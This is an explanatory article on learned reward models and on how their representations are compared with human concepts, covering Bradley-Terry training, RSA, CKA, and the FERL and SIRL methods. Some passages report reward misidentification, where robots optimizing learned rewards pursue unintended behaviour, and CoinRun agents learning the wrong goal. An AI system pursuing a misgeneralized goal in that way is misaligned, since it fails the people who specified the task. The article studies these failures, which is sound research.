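# Measuring agreement between human concepts and the learned representations behind reward functions

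## Learned rewards, representations and human concepts

A reward function assigns a number to an outcome, and reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to increase that number. Engineers can write the function by hand for a game with a score, but they usually cannot for a helpful answer or a robot that carries coffee across a cluttered table. Instead, they collect human judgments and train a reward model to predict them. The reward model turns each input into a representation, a long vector of internal activations whose meanings nobody chooses, and computes the score from it.

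Several lines of research try to measure how well such representations match human concepts, for example whether the vector contains anything that corresponds to the tilt of the cup or the honesty of the answer. Every reward model is eventually used in situations that its training data did not cover, and a match could help its designers predict whether it will rank them sensibly.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

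People find it easier to say which of two outcomes they prefer than to put a number on either, and most reward models learn from such pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the pairs to scores. In the form that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, every item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, then

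P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If a robot can carry a cup along path A, which scores −0.5, or path B, which scores −2, the difference is 1.5, and the formula gives a probability of about 82% that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, in practice by minimizing a loss equal to the sum of the negative logarithms of their probabilities. A choice of A adds 0.20 to the loss and a choice of B adds 1.70, so less probable choices have more influence on the model.

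Only the difference between two scores affects how well they fit a choice, so scores of 99.5 and 98 fit as well as scores of 1.5 and 0. For language models, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that one can add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the fit. A score of 3 is therefore meaningful only relative to the model's scores for other responses to the same prompt.

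### Encoder and reward head

Developers of reward models for text usually start with a language model that has already learned to predict words and attach a small linear layer to it. The model processes a prompt and an answer, and the layer computes a score from the vector of activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) by multiplying each entry by a weight and adding up the results. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this step as multiplying a vector with d entries by a matrix of size d × 1. Everything that produces the vector is called the encoder, and the layer that turns it into a score is called the reward head. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, the encoder comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and the reward head is a single linear layer.

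The division between encoder and linear head matters because the head can only reweigh what the encoder's vector contains. If the encoder gives two situations the same vector, they get the same score, however much people would care about the difference. Training on comparisons usually changes the encoder and the head together. Newer, generative reward models first write a critique of the answer and then derive a score from the critique, so they fit this division less well.

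### Human features and robot features

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the problem, using the example of a robot carrying a mug of coffee. The person watching cares about whether the movement is efficient, which way up the mug is, and how close it comes to their possessions.

In their account, neither the human nor the robot sees the full state of the world. The human observes o_H through the senses, and the robot observes o_R through cameras and joint sensors. The human condenses o_H into a small set of task-relevant features, φ_H(o_H), and has a reward r_H that is a function of those features. The robot condenses o_R into its own features, φ_R(o_R), and learns a reward r_θ over them. The choices the human gives as feedback depend on φ_H, but the learning algorithm fits them as if they depended on φ_R. Where the two sets of features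 differ, the algorithm may recover the wrong reward, and optimizing it makes the robot behave wrongly.

Bobu and colleagues ask four things of a robot's representation. It should capture everything that matters to the person and nothing that doesn't, it should demand little human effort to learn, and people should be able to understand it. They condense most of this into one measure of alignment:

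ψ(φ_R, φ_H) = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ · dim(Φ_R).

The measure finds the linear map F that best reconstructs the human's features from the robot's, sums the squared errors over all states, and negates the sum so that smaller errors mean better alignment. It then subtracts a penalty for every dimension the robot's representation uses. The map has to be linear because a complicated one would need many human labels to fit. The penalty discourages irrelevant features, which may happen to correlate with the relevant ones. The measure is useful as a precise definition of "the same features", but Bobu and colleagues offer no practical way to optimize it, and it requires some access to the human's features, φ_H, which exist only in that person's head.

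### Two rewards that fit the same comparisons

A numerical example can show how a wrong reward survives training. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) defines two features for a robot arm holding a cup. Tilt measures how far the gripper is from pointing up, and is 0 when the cup is upright and 1 when it is on its side. Laptop closeness is 0.3 metres minus the horizontal distance between the gripper and the laptop, or zero if they are more than 0.3 metres apart.

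Suppose a person's reward is −4 times tilt minus 10 times laptop closeness. In every training scene, the laptop stands at the left edge of the table and all paths run parallel to that edge. We measure each path where it is level with the laptop. In path A from the earlier example, an upright cup passes 25 centimetres from the laptop, which gives a closeness of 0.05 and a score of −0.5. In path B, an upright cup passes 10 centimetres away, which gives a closeness of 0.2 and a score of −2.

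A robot might instead have no laptop detector, only a feature for closeness to the left edge of the table, with the same 30-centimetre cutoff. In the training scenes, this feature always has the same value as closeness to the laptop. A reward of −4 times tilt minus 10 times edge closeness therefore fits every comparison exactly as well as the person's own reward, so it also passes any test on held-out comparisons from the same table.

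Then somebody moves the laptop to a spot 80 centimetres from the left edge. Path C goes straight over it, and path D runs 10 centimetres from the edge, where there is nothing to spill on. The person's reward gives C a score of −3 and D a score of 0, so the person is 95% likely to choose D. The robot's reward gives C a score of 0 and D a score of −2, so the robot predicts with 88% confidence that people will prefer C.

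Intended generalization failed here. A reward generalizes as intended if it ranks new situations as its designers would, even when the training data fit several rules. The laptop's position relative to the path is a reward-relevant distinction, meaning a difference between situations that changes how people would rank them. In the training scenes, it never varied independently of the position of the table's edge.

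Adding the missing feature does not guarantee that the robot will rank new paths correctly. Even with both laptop closeness and edge closeness, any division of the weight of 10 between them fits the old comparisons equally well. If a fraction *a* of the weight goes to the laptop, path C scores −3*a* and path D scores −2(1 − *a*), so the robot ranks them correctly only if *a* is above 0.4. The old comparisons do not constrain *a*, so its value depends on the training method, chance, or what the encoder could already represent easily. One comparison with the laptop somewhere else would have helped, but a designer has to know which object to move, and real tables hold many. The robot task in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has eight candidate features, including the distances to a laptop, a person, an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. For each feature, a language model judges whether a typical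 person would expect that ignoring it commonly leads to a clearly undesirable outcome.

The same failure occurs in experiments. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons generated from a known true reward. In one task, an arm feeds a patient with a spoon. The learned reward predicted 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, yet a robot that optimized it succeeded only 60% of the time, against 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. The learned reward had picked up the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. The two agree when the spoon approaches from the front, as it nearly always did in the data, but they differ behind the patient's head, where the learned reward kept rising. In an itch-scratching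 task, accuracy was 92.8% and the success rate was about 1%. The learned rewards scored the bad behaviour above the good, so the failures came from the rewards rather than the optimizer. Tien and colleagues had made sure that the input contained everything needed to work out the true reward, so these robots are more like the robot with both features than the robot without a laptop detector.

Reward models for text show a milder version of this. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, and turned each into five reward models. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points for every task and model size. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidate summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time.

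More recently, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that such disagreements vary systematically with the pretrained model a reward model is built on. They had reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the one built on Google's Gemma ranked variants of "Love" highest and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the gap between the two families narrowed early and then stopped closing. Mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 preference comparisons or more, and reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many.

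One-word answers show only a small part of how a reward function behaves. Still, Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in the base models' word probabilities before any reward training, so in this case a measurement of the starting model predicted how the reward would lean. They measured what the base models were likely to write, not how well the models' internal vectors match human concepts. Whether measuring that match would be equally predictive is a separate question.

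A reward that generalizes as intended is also not enough to ensure safe behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always to the right during training. Agents could learn the wrong goal, running right instead of fetching the coin, even though the reward was correct.

### What "agreement" can mean

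Researchers may mean any of three things when they say a representation agrees with human concepts, and the coffee robot can satisfy one without the others.

Agreement between human concepts and a learned representation may mean that the two have the same similarity structure: the more alike people find two scenes, the closer together the scenes lie in the representation. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) both summarize this match in a single score, without requiring named features. But two photographs of a table with a bowl, a fork, an apple and a laptop look much alike wherever the laptop stands. A representation can reproduce that judgment and still barely encode the laptop's position, even though the ranking of paths depends on it.

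Agreement may also mean that the representation contains the same nameable attributes, so that the tilt of the cup, for example, can be read off the vector. This is typically done with a probe, a small model trained for the purpose. ψ measures this kind of agreement, based on how well a linear map recovers the human's features. The robot with both features has no recovery error. Its score drops slightly because of the superfluous dimension, but its reward may still depend entirely on the edge of the table.

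In the most demanding sense, agreement is causal, meaning that the score changes when the things people care about change, and only then. A researcher can test this by moving the laptop, leaving everything else alone, and checking the score. This tests the encoder and head together and comes closest to measuring intended generalization, though nobody can try every possible change.

These meanings of agreement are only loosely linked. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* that similar representations are neither necessary for similar outputs nor a guarantee of them. They give the example of quicksort and bubblesort, which work quite differently but return the same list. They still think representations are worth measuring, because what a system represents at the outset constrains what it will learn to output. They also warn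 that the choice of test items can inflate measured agreement. Shape and texture go together in ordinary photographs, for example, which can hide the fact that people and networks rely on different ones. By the same logic, any comparison of features on scenes from the old table would show perfect agreement between the owner and the robot without a laptop detector.

Researchers disagree about what to measure. Some want encoders that reproduce human similarity judgments in general, hoping that a reward built on them will reflect human distinctions in any task. Others want to match only the features that matter for the task at hand and have people teach them directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person teaches a missing feature by guiding the robot from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. A third approach uses probes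 to find out which named attributes an existing reward model's representation encodes. Advocates of concept-based rewards prefer to build named attributes into the model, so that the score is computed from quantities a person can inspect and correct. Others set aside the model's internals and test how the reward ranks new cases, since that ranking is what its designers wanted from it.

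## The case for matching human similarity judgments

Some researchers want encoders to reproduce human similarity judgments in general. Their argument starts from how people learn. Someone who learns that one mushroom is poisonous avoids similar ones. If a model judges similarity as people do, it should extend feedback about one case to the same cases people would.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) applies this idea to a household robot whose owner penalizes it for stealing candy. The owner wants the robot to avoid other acts that people consider harmful as well, without first trying each one. Which other acts the robot learns to avoid depends on which ones its encoder places near stealing candy. Wynn and colleagues describe a human-like representation as helpful but not sufficient for learning values.

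Psychology offers some support for the premise. In the generalized context model, which Robert Nosofsky proposed in the 1980s, people classify a new item by comparing it with examples they remember. The probability that they put it in a category is its total similarity to the examples in that category, divided by its total similarity to the examples in all categories. The model has a long record in experiments on category learning, but sorting pictures is simpler than judging actions.

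Muttenthaler and colleagues give another reason to work on representations as well as outputs. Good behavior in a narrow test cannot show whether a model shares human values or only appears to. They suggest that a human-like similarity structure could at least prepare a model for more targeted methods.

### Collecting the judgments

The most direct way to measure similarity is to show people two items and ask them to rate how similar they are. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used similarity ratings of rock photographs on a scale from 1 to 9. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of items, so 360 photographs make 64,620 pairs, and most had only one or two ratings.

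Arrangement tasks are faster. A participant drags pictures around a screen until similar ones are close together, and a single arrangement of 20 pictures gives 190 distances. But a screen has only two dimensions, and people may judge similarity along more than two, so experimenters often ask for several arrangements of different subsets.

In an odd-one-out task, people see three items and choose the one that fits least well. They don't need a rating scale, and the third item gives them something to compare the other two with. *From photos to sketches* defines the similarity of two objects as the fraction of their shared trials in which people chose the third object. If a dog and a horse appear together in 50 trials, and people choose the third object in 40 of them, the similarity is 0.8.

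Much of this work uses THINGS, a collection of more than 26,000 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. There are about 1.06 billion possible triplets of these kinds, so researchers collect people's choices for a small sample and fit a model to predict the rest. The model gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative and many close to zero. Multiplying two objects' lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives their similarity. The more similar two objects in a triplet are, the higher the probability the model assigns to people picking the third as the odd one out.

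The first such embedding of THINGS, from 2020, had 49 dimensions. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses a later one with 66 dimensions, based on 4.7 million choices. People can give the dimensions names such as "red", "round" or "animal-related", although nobody specified the dimensions in advance. *Core dimensions of human material perception* applies the same approach to materials, deriving 36 dimensions from 1.8 million judgments of 600 photographs.

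These embeddings have limits as a standard for rewards. The THINGS choices used one photograph of each kind of object, so if the apple was red, the embedding represents apples as red. More importantly, a reward model has to score answers or actions, and people's judgments of objects may be little help with those. Wynn and colleagues therefore collected new similarity judgments for 50 short descriptions of actions, which make 1,225 pairs.

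### The noise ceiling

People disagree about similarity, which limits how well any model can predict their judgments. Researchers call this limit the noise ceiling. Suppose 60% of people reject the first item of a triplet, 30% the second and 10% the third. A model does best by always predicting the first item, and it will be right 60% of the time. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) estimates the ceiling by averaging the share of the most popular choice over many triplets. Only one person had seen each triplet, so the paper pools triplets that showed the same classes of object.

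A common way to estimate the highest correlation a model could reach is to split the participants into two groups and correlate their averages. *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks* reports an experiment in which 16 people searched for the odd object in a display, which takes longer when the objects look alike. The average search times of the two halves correlated at 0.91 across 496 pairs of objects. By the standard formula for reliability, a model that captured the shared pattern perfectly would correlate with either half at the square root of 0.91, or about 0.95, so a correlation of 0.90 would be close to the best possible.

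The ceiling can be much lower when data are sparse. Sanders and colleagues found only modest correlations between the models' ratings and human ratings of individual pairs of rocks, probably because few people had rated each pair. When they averaged the ratings by type of rock, most models agreed strongly with people. They also used the generalized context model to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten types. Distances derived from the ratings of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave better predictions than distances derived from human ratings. A model's mismatch with human data may therefore be partly due to limitations in the data.

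Some disagreement, however, reflects real differences in people's concepts rather than noise. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite evidence that people differ in how they conceive of animals, social groups, and abstract matters such as war and taxes. Averaging over such differences produces a similarity structure that may not match any individual's, which is a problem if the reward is supposed to reflect one person's preferences.

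### Representational similarity analysis

A human rating and a vector of activations have no units in common. Neuroscientists had the same problem comparing electrode recordings from monkeys with brain scans of people. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids it by comparing relations between items instead of the items themselves.

The researcher first chooses a set of items and computes a dissimilarity for every pair, separately for each system. For a network, this is often 1 minus the correlation between the two activation vectors. The researcher then lists each pair once, leaving out each item's comparison with itself, and correlates the two lists. Spearman correlation, a common choice, compares only the ranks.

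Stealing candy, stealing a bicycle, buying candy and buying a bicycle form six pairs of actions. In this example, each pair has an invented dissimilarity between 0 and 1.

| Pair | Human (rank) | Model (rank) | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal candy, steal bicycle | 0.30 (1) | 0.25 (2) | 1 |
| Steal candy, buy candy | 0.35 (2) | 0.20 (1) | 1 |
| Buy candy, buy bicycle | 0.40 (3) | 0.35 (4) | 1 |
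| Steal bicycle, buy bicycle | 0.45 (4) | 0.30 (3) | 1 |
| Steal candy, buy bicycle | 0.80 (5) | 0.70 (5) | 0 |
| Steal bicycle, buy candy | 0.85 (6) | 0.75 (6) | 0 |

The model swaps ranks 1 and 2, and ranks 3 and 4. The squared rank differences add up to 4, and with m = 6 pairs, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 · 4 / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886.

That is a high score, even though the model considers stealing candy more like buying candy than like stealing a bicycle.

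RSA with Spearman correlation compares only the ranks of the dissimilarities, so stretching them without changing their order doesn't affect the score. The effect of rotation depends on the dissimilarity measure, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. Rotating a representation mixes its features across units but preserves the Euclidean distances between items, so RSA based on those distances gives the same score. If the dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two items' representations, rotation can change the score.

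### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares dot products instead of ranked dissimilarities. Let V be a matrix with one row of activations for each item, and let W be the corresponding matrix for the other system, such as an embedding of human judgments. Subtract the mean from each column. Then K = VVᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of items in the first system, L = WWᵀ does the same for the second, and linear CKA is

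CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all entries of the matrices. The score is 1 if K and L are proportional, and 0 if the two representations have no linear relation.

For example, suppose the human embedding of the four actions has two coordinates. The first is 1.2 for a theft and −1.2 for a purchase, and the second is 1 for candy and −1 for a bicycle. The model's embedding has the same two coordinates with the magnitudes swapped, so the first is 1 or −1 and the second is 1.2 or −1.2. The linear CKA between the two embeddings is then 0.94.

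Linear CKA does not change when the activations are rotated or all scaled by the same factor. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) note in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that it is equivalent to RSA when RSA includes an extra centering step. Researchers estimate CKA in several ways, and Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that the choice can change the score considerably. The usual estimate is biased, and Klabunde and colleagues recommend a corrected one, especially when there are fewer items than units.

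Both measures are sensitive to the relative size of the features. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. Linear regression can recover each system from the other, so they are identical by that measure but very different by RSA. Sanders and colleagues found a real case of this kind. In an eight-dimensional space based on GPT-4o's ratings, the dimension that best matched the human red-green dimension correlated with it at only 0.32. With ten dimensions, the correlation rose to 0.80, so the ratings did contain information about hue, but spread over additional dimensions.

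Regression and similarity scores are both useful for evaluating a reward model. A linear reward head can give a large weight to a feature that varies little if fitting the feedback requires it, which favours regression. But with little feedback, the head will usually rely on features that vary a lot, and similarity scores are sensitive to how much each feature varies.

### From similarity matrices to predicted rewards

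Wynn and colleagues make the connection between similarity and reward explicit using Gaussian process regression. This method predicts the value of a new item from the values of known items, based on how similar they are. A function called a kernel supplies the similarities, and the method treats them as covariances. Suppose a person has rated some actions, and let y be the list of ratings. Let K be the matrix of similarities among the rated actions, and K\* the matrix of similarities between the rated actions and the new ones. The predicted ratings of the new actions are

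ŷ = K\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y.

The encoder affects the prediction only through the two similarity matrices. K\* determines how much each rating counts for each new action, and K⁻¹ corrects for overlap, so that two nearly identical rated actions do not count twice. If a small term is added to K for noise, the same formula gives the predictions of a linear reward head fitted to numerical ratings by penalized least squares on a fixed encoder. Rotating the encoder's vectors does not change their dot products or these predictions, so a measure that ignores rotation loses no information that affects the predictions.

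The simplest case has two rated actions and one new one. Let every action have a similarity of 1 to itself, let p be the similarity between the two rated actions, and let c be the similarity of the new action to each of them. The formula becomes

ŷ = c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + p).

Suppose a person rates stealing candy and stealing a bicycle at −5 each, and we want to predict their rating of stealing a wallet. If human judgments put the similarity between the two rated actions at p = 0.5 and the similarity of each to stealing a wallet at c = 0.6, the prediction is −4. An encoder that gets p right but puts c at 0.4 predicts −2.7, an error of 1.3. An encoder that gets c right but puts p at 0.7 predicts −3.5, an error of 0.5. In this example, misjudging similarity to the new action by 0.2 causes more than twice the prediction error of misjudging similarity between the rated actions by the same amount.

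If an encoder's value for the train-to-test similarity c is off by ε, the prediction is off by ε|y₁ + y₂| / (1 + p). If its value for the similarity p between the training items is off by ε, giving p′, the prediction is off by the same expression multiplied by c / (1 + p′). This factor is below 1 whenever the similarities lie between 0 and 1, so an error in the train-to-test similarity changes the prediction more than an equal error in the similarity between the training items.

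Wynn and colleagues extend the result to any number n of rated actions, but the formula they print does not reduce to the one above when n is 2. The matrices they start from give

ŷ = c · Σy / (1 + (n − 1)p),

where Σy is the sum of the ratings. With this formula, a small error in c costs more than an equal error in p only as long as c is less than p + 1/(n − 1). With the similarities from the example, that holds for up to ten rated actions. At eleven the two errors cost the same, and beyond that, errors among the rated actions cost more. The claim is therefore secure for two training items but depends on the similarities when there are many, although in Wynn and colleagues' experiments with human ratings, train-to-test errors did matter more.

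If human and model similarities have the same mean and standard deviation σ, and their correlation (the alignment score) is ρ, their differences have a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)). When the correlation falls from 1 to 0.95, this rises from 0 to 0.32σ, but a further fall to 0.90 raises it only to 0.45σ. Differences grow fastest near perfect agreement, so even a high correlation leaves room for sizeable mistakes about individual pairs.

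The derivation relies on strong simplifications. The bound on the differences treats the entries of a similarity matrix as independent draws from a single zero-mean distribution, but real similarities constrain one another. If A is very similar to B, and B to C, then A cannot be very different from C. The comparison of the two kinds of error assumes that all rated actions are equally similar to each other and to the new action, which rules out the interesting case of a new action that resembles one rated action and not another. The derivation also assumes a fixed encoder, whereas most reward-model training updates the encoder.

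Wynn and colleagues measure error by comparing the model's prediction with the prediction the same method would make from human similarities, rather than with the person's actual opinion of the new action. Their argument therefore supports human-like similarities only if people's values vary smoothly with their similarity judgments, and the example of the laptop on the table shows that they may not.

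Closer agreement with people may not always help a model learn, either. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who found a U-shaped relation between agreement and the ability to learn new tasks from a few examples. Models with very high or very low agreement needed much less data than those in between.

### Asymmetry and context

The case for matching human similarity judgments assumes that any two items have one fixed similarity, which is the same in both directions. In 1977, the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human judgments violate both parts of this assumption. His participants tended to judge North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea, and their judgments of the same items changed with the other items on display. Distances, dot products, and the covariances in a Gaussian process are all symmetric by definition.

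Similarity judgments also depend on the instructions people are given. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, people compared 190 kinds of object by appearance, by concept, or by where they would expect to find them. Someone might match a garden hose with a snake when judging appearance, but with a watering can when judging concept. An encoder with a single fixed similarity for each pair cannot reproduce both answers.

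Nosofsky showed in 1986 that a geometric model can deal with much of the context problem if it gives the dimensions different weights in different contexts. In a weighted version of his model, the distance between items i and j is

dᵢⱼ = √(Σ wₘ(xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)²),

where xᵢₘ is the position of item i on dimension m, and wₘ is the attention that people pay to that dimension. Someone who is deciding what to report to the police would give theft a large weight, so stealing candy and stealing a bicycle would move closer together relative to the other pairs. Someone choosing a birthday present would pay more attention to the difference between candy and a bicycle. The items keep their positions, and only the weights change.

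Born and colleagues built a similar mechanism into image encoders. A small network takes a context image c and produces a matrix A_c. The similarity of images i and j is then xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the images' vectors after a learned linear adjustment. In each triplet, the model pairs the two most similar images, and the third is the odd one out. In one example, the triplet consists of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The version without context pairs the two vehicles and rejects the dog. When the context is a picture of a deer, both people and the context-sensitive model reject the canoe.

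The researchers tested this with three encoders, each in its original form and in a version already fine-tuned on human similarity judgments. For the fine-tuned version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 59.8% with the linear adjustment alone and to 68.7% with context added. Guessing would give 33%. Across all six versions, adding context raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points over the linear adjustment alone. Even for encoders fine-tuned on human judgments, then, assigning each pair a fixed similarity lowered accuracy considerably.

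The size of the gain should be interpreted with some caution because the odd-one-out triplets were built from a different task. Participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues combined these two with one of the rejected images to make a triplet, and used the central image as the context. This assumes that the two chosen images are also more similar to each other than to the rejected one. Also, a model without the context image has no information about what people were comparing the others with, so part of the gain may come simply from providing that information.

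The new method does not solve the problem of asymmetry, because swapping i and j leaves xᵢᵀA_c xⱼ unchanged. Born and colleagues leave asymmetric comparisons to future work. The symmetry does help the theory, because each context yields a similarity matrix that a Gaussian process can use, and Wynn and colleagues' argument can then apply within that context. But designers would need to know which context applies when the reward is used. For example, two paths past a laptop may be practically the same when the robot's cup is empty but very different when it is full.

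## The case for matching only the features people care about in the task

If similarity depends on context, a designer could match only the features that matter for the task, rather than a general human-like similarity structure. The roboticists Andreea Bobu, Anca Dragan, Andi Peng and their co-authors take this view. Someone watching a robot carry coffee may notice the colour of the mug and the pattern of the tablecloth, but neither affects which path they prefer. Bobu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often ignore such details, so the reward can leave them out.

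A network that looks for these features by itself while learning the reward from demonstrations may misidentify them. If a person guides the cup around a laptop once, they may want to protect the laptop, or they may just like curved paths. Bobu and Peng argue in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* that demonstrations show how to do a task and only indirectly what matters in it. They propose that people teach the representation first, with input designed for that purpose, and the reward afterwards.

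Features can also remain useful when the reward changes. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe an owner who wants a favourite mug carried close to the table in case it slips, but on other days wants the robot to keep well above the table. Height matters in both cases, so a robot that has learned this feature only needs to learn a new weight for it.

### Teaching a missing feature

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (FERL) starts with a robot whose reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. Suppose the robot has features for a cup's tilt and height above the table, but none for a laptop. When the robot carries the cup over the laptop, the owner pushes its arm aside.

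The robot first checks whether its features can explain the push. It works out how the push changed the known features along the path, and then finds the most efficient push that would have changed them by the same amount. If a_H is the actual push and a\*_H the efficient one, the robot's confidence in its features is

β̂ ∝ 1 / (‖a_H‖² − ‖a\*_H‖²).

Suppose the owner pushes with a strength of 4. If the push mainly lowers the cup, the efficient push might have a strength of 3.9, which gives a confidence of 1/(16 − 15.21) = 1.27. If the owner's push moves the cup sideways and hardly affects tilt or height, a push of strength 1 might have changed the known features just as much, so confidence is only 1/(16 − 1) = 0.07. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot asks the owner to teach it a new feature.

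This test comes from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Earlier methods tracked which candidate objective was most likely to be right, but not whether any of them was right.

The owner teaches the feature through traces. They place the gripper above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and lead it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The method uses only the order of the states, so the owner doesn't need to put a number on any position. Each state on the trace should have a higher feature value than all later ones. A trace of 31 states therefore provides 31 · 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces provide 4,650.

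A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to feature values instead of rewards. One part of the loss raises the probability that state s ranks above state s′ whenever s comes first in a pair. The other part pushes that probability towards 0.5 when s and s′ are both starting points or both end points of two traces, so that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero, returns to the push it could not explain, and adjusts the weight according to how much the push changed the feature.

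Traces contain information that good demonstrations lack. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* points out that they include bad states, such as the cup right above the laptop, and that they rank states by one feature at a time. This could have helped the robot that confused the laptop with the edge of the table. A trace parallel to the edge leads away from the laptop without getting any farther from the edge, so closeness to the edge cannot explain the trace. Closeness to that spot on the table could still explain it, unless somebody moves the laptop between traces. The researchers did vary the laptop's position during teaching when the feature had to work for new positions.

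### Comparison with end-to-end learning

An expert taught six features to a robot arm with seven joints, recording 20 traces for each, or 40 for the two more complex ones. The researchers compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 states across the arm's reach. Four traces were enough for the robot to learn height above the table or closeness to the laptop well. It learned the most complex feature, which penalizes passing over or between two objects, only roughly. Spurious correlations made it difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so the researchers chose by hand which of the two to use for each feature.

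They then compared FERL with deep inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL infers a reward from demonstrations, assuming that people are more likely to choose paths with higher rewards. In the deep version, a single network learns the features and the reward together from raw positions. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The IRL network also received those two features, and its demonstrations averaged 61 states, compared with 31 for FERL's traces.

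FERL's rewards were closer to the true reward than IRL's, regardless of the amount of data (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). FERL's error fell consistently as the number of traces grew, while IRL's error showed no such trend. The robot also planned better paths with FERL's rewards, as scored by the true reward on 100 pairs of start and goal positions. Many of the test states were far from the training traces, but these tasks used the version of the laptop feature in which the laptop does not move.

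Twelve people who were new to FERL also taught three features, using a mouse to drag a simulated arm. Their features were not significantly worse than an expert's (p = 0.096), though with so few people the study could easily have missed a real difference. When one of these features filled the gap in the robot's knowledge, FERL still learned a more accurate reward than IRL, even though IRL had expert demonstrations on the physical arm.

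Teaching features separately helps only if people teach them well. When the robot started with no features and had to learn a reward with three, FERL did better than IRL with traces from an expert, but had no reliable advantage with traces from novices. FERL used 10 traces per feature and 3 demonstrations, while IRL used 30 demonstrations. The simulator may be part of the reason, since it is hard to judge distances in three dimensions on a flat screen. In their later review, Bobu and colleagues put the error with a good feature set at a third of the error with raw input, and the error with a noisy set at about the same level as raw input.

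### Asking which behaviours are alike

FERL requires people to know which feature they want to teach, but they cannot always break their judgments down into features. In Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL), people instead see three paths and pick the two that are most alike. This is the odd-one-out task applied to robot behaviour, with the robot's possible tasks in mind. Two paths that keep low and avoid the laptop should count as similar even if one goes left and the other right.

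Let d be the squared distance between the encoder's vectors for two paths. If a person picks P₁ and P₂ as the similar pair and N is the odd one out, the loss is

max(d(P₁, P₂) − d(P₁, N) + α, 0) + max(d(P₂, P₁) − d(P₂, N) + α, 0).

The loss is zero when N's distance from each path exceeds the distance between P₁ and P₂ by at least the margin α. Suppose α is 1, P₁ and P₂ are 1 apart, and N is 1.5 from P₁ and 3 from P₂. The first term is 0.5 and the second is 0, so training still has to move N away from P₁ or bring P₁ and P₂ closer together. After this training, the encoder stays fixed, and a network on top of it learns each person's reward from ordinary comparisons.

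Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people, in a small grid world and on a simulated arm where each path was represented by 2,037 input numbers. The true rewards in both were weighted sums of four features. The researchers compared SIRL with an encoder trained to reconstruct its input, encoders trained on preferences, and a network with random weights. They measured how well a linear map could recover the four features from each encoder, much as ψ does, and how accurately rewards built on each encoder predicted held-out comparisons for 20 reward functions.

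With 1,000 similarity questions, SIRL did best on both measures in both environments. With only 100, its rewards for the arm were no better than the reconstruction encoder's, and one version performed at chance. The random network often beat the encoders trained on preferences. The researchers suggest that those encoders had learned features that only correlated with the training preferences, and that a wrong bias can be worse than no bias.

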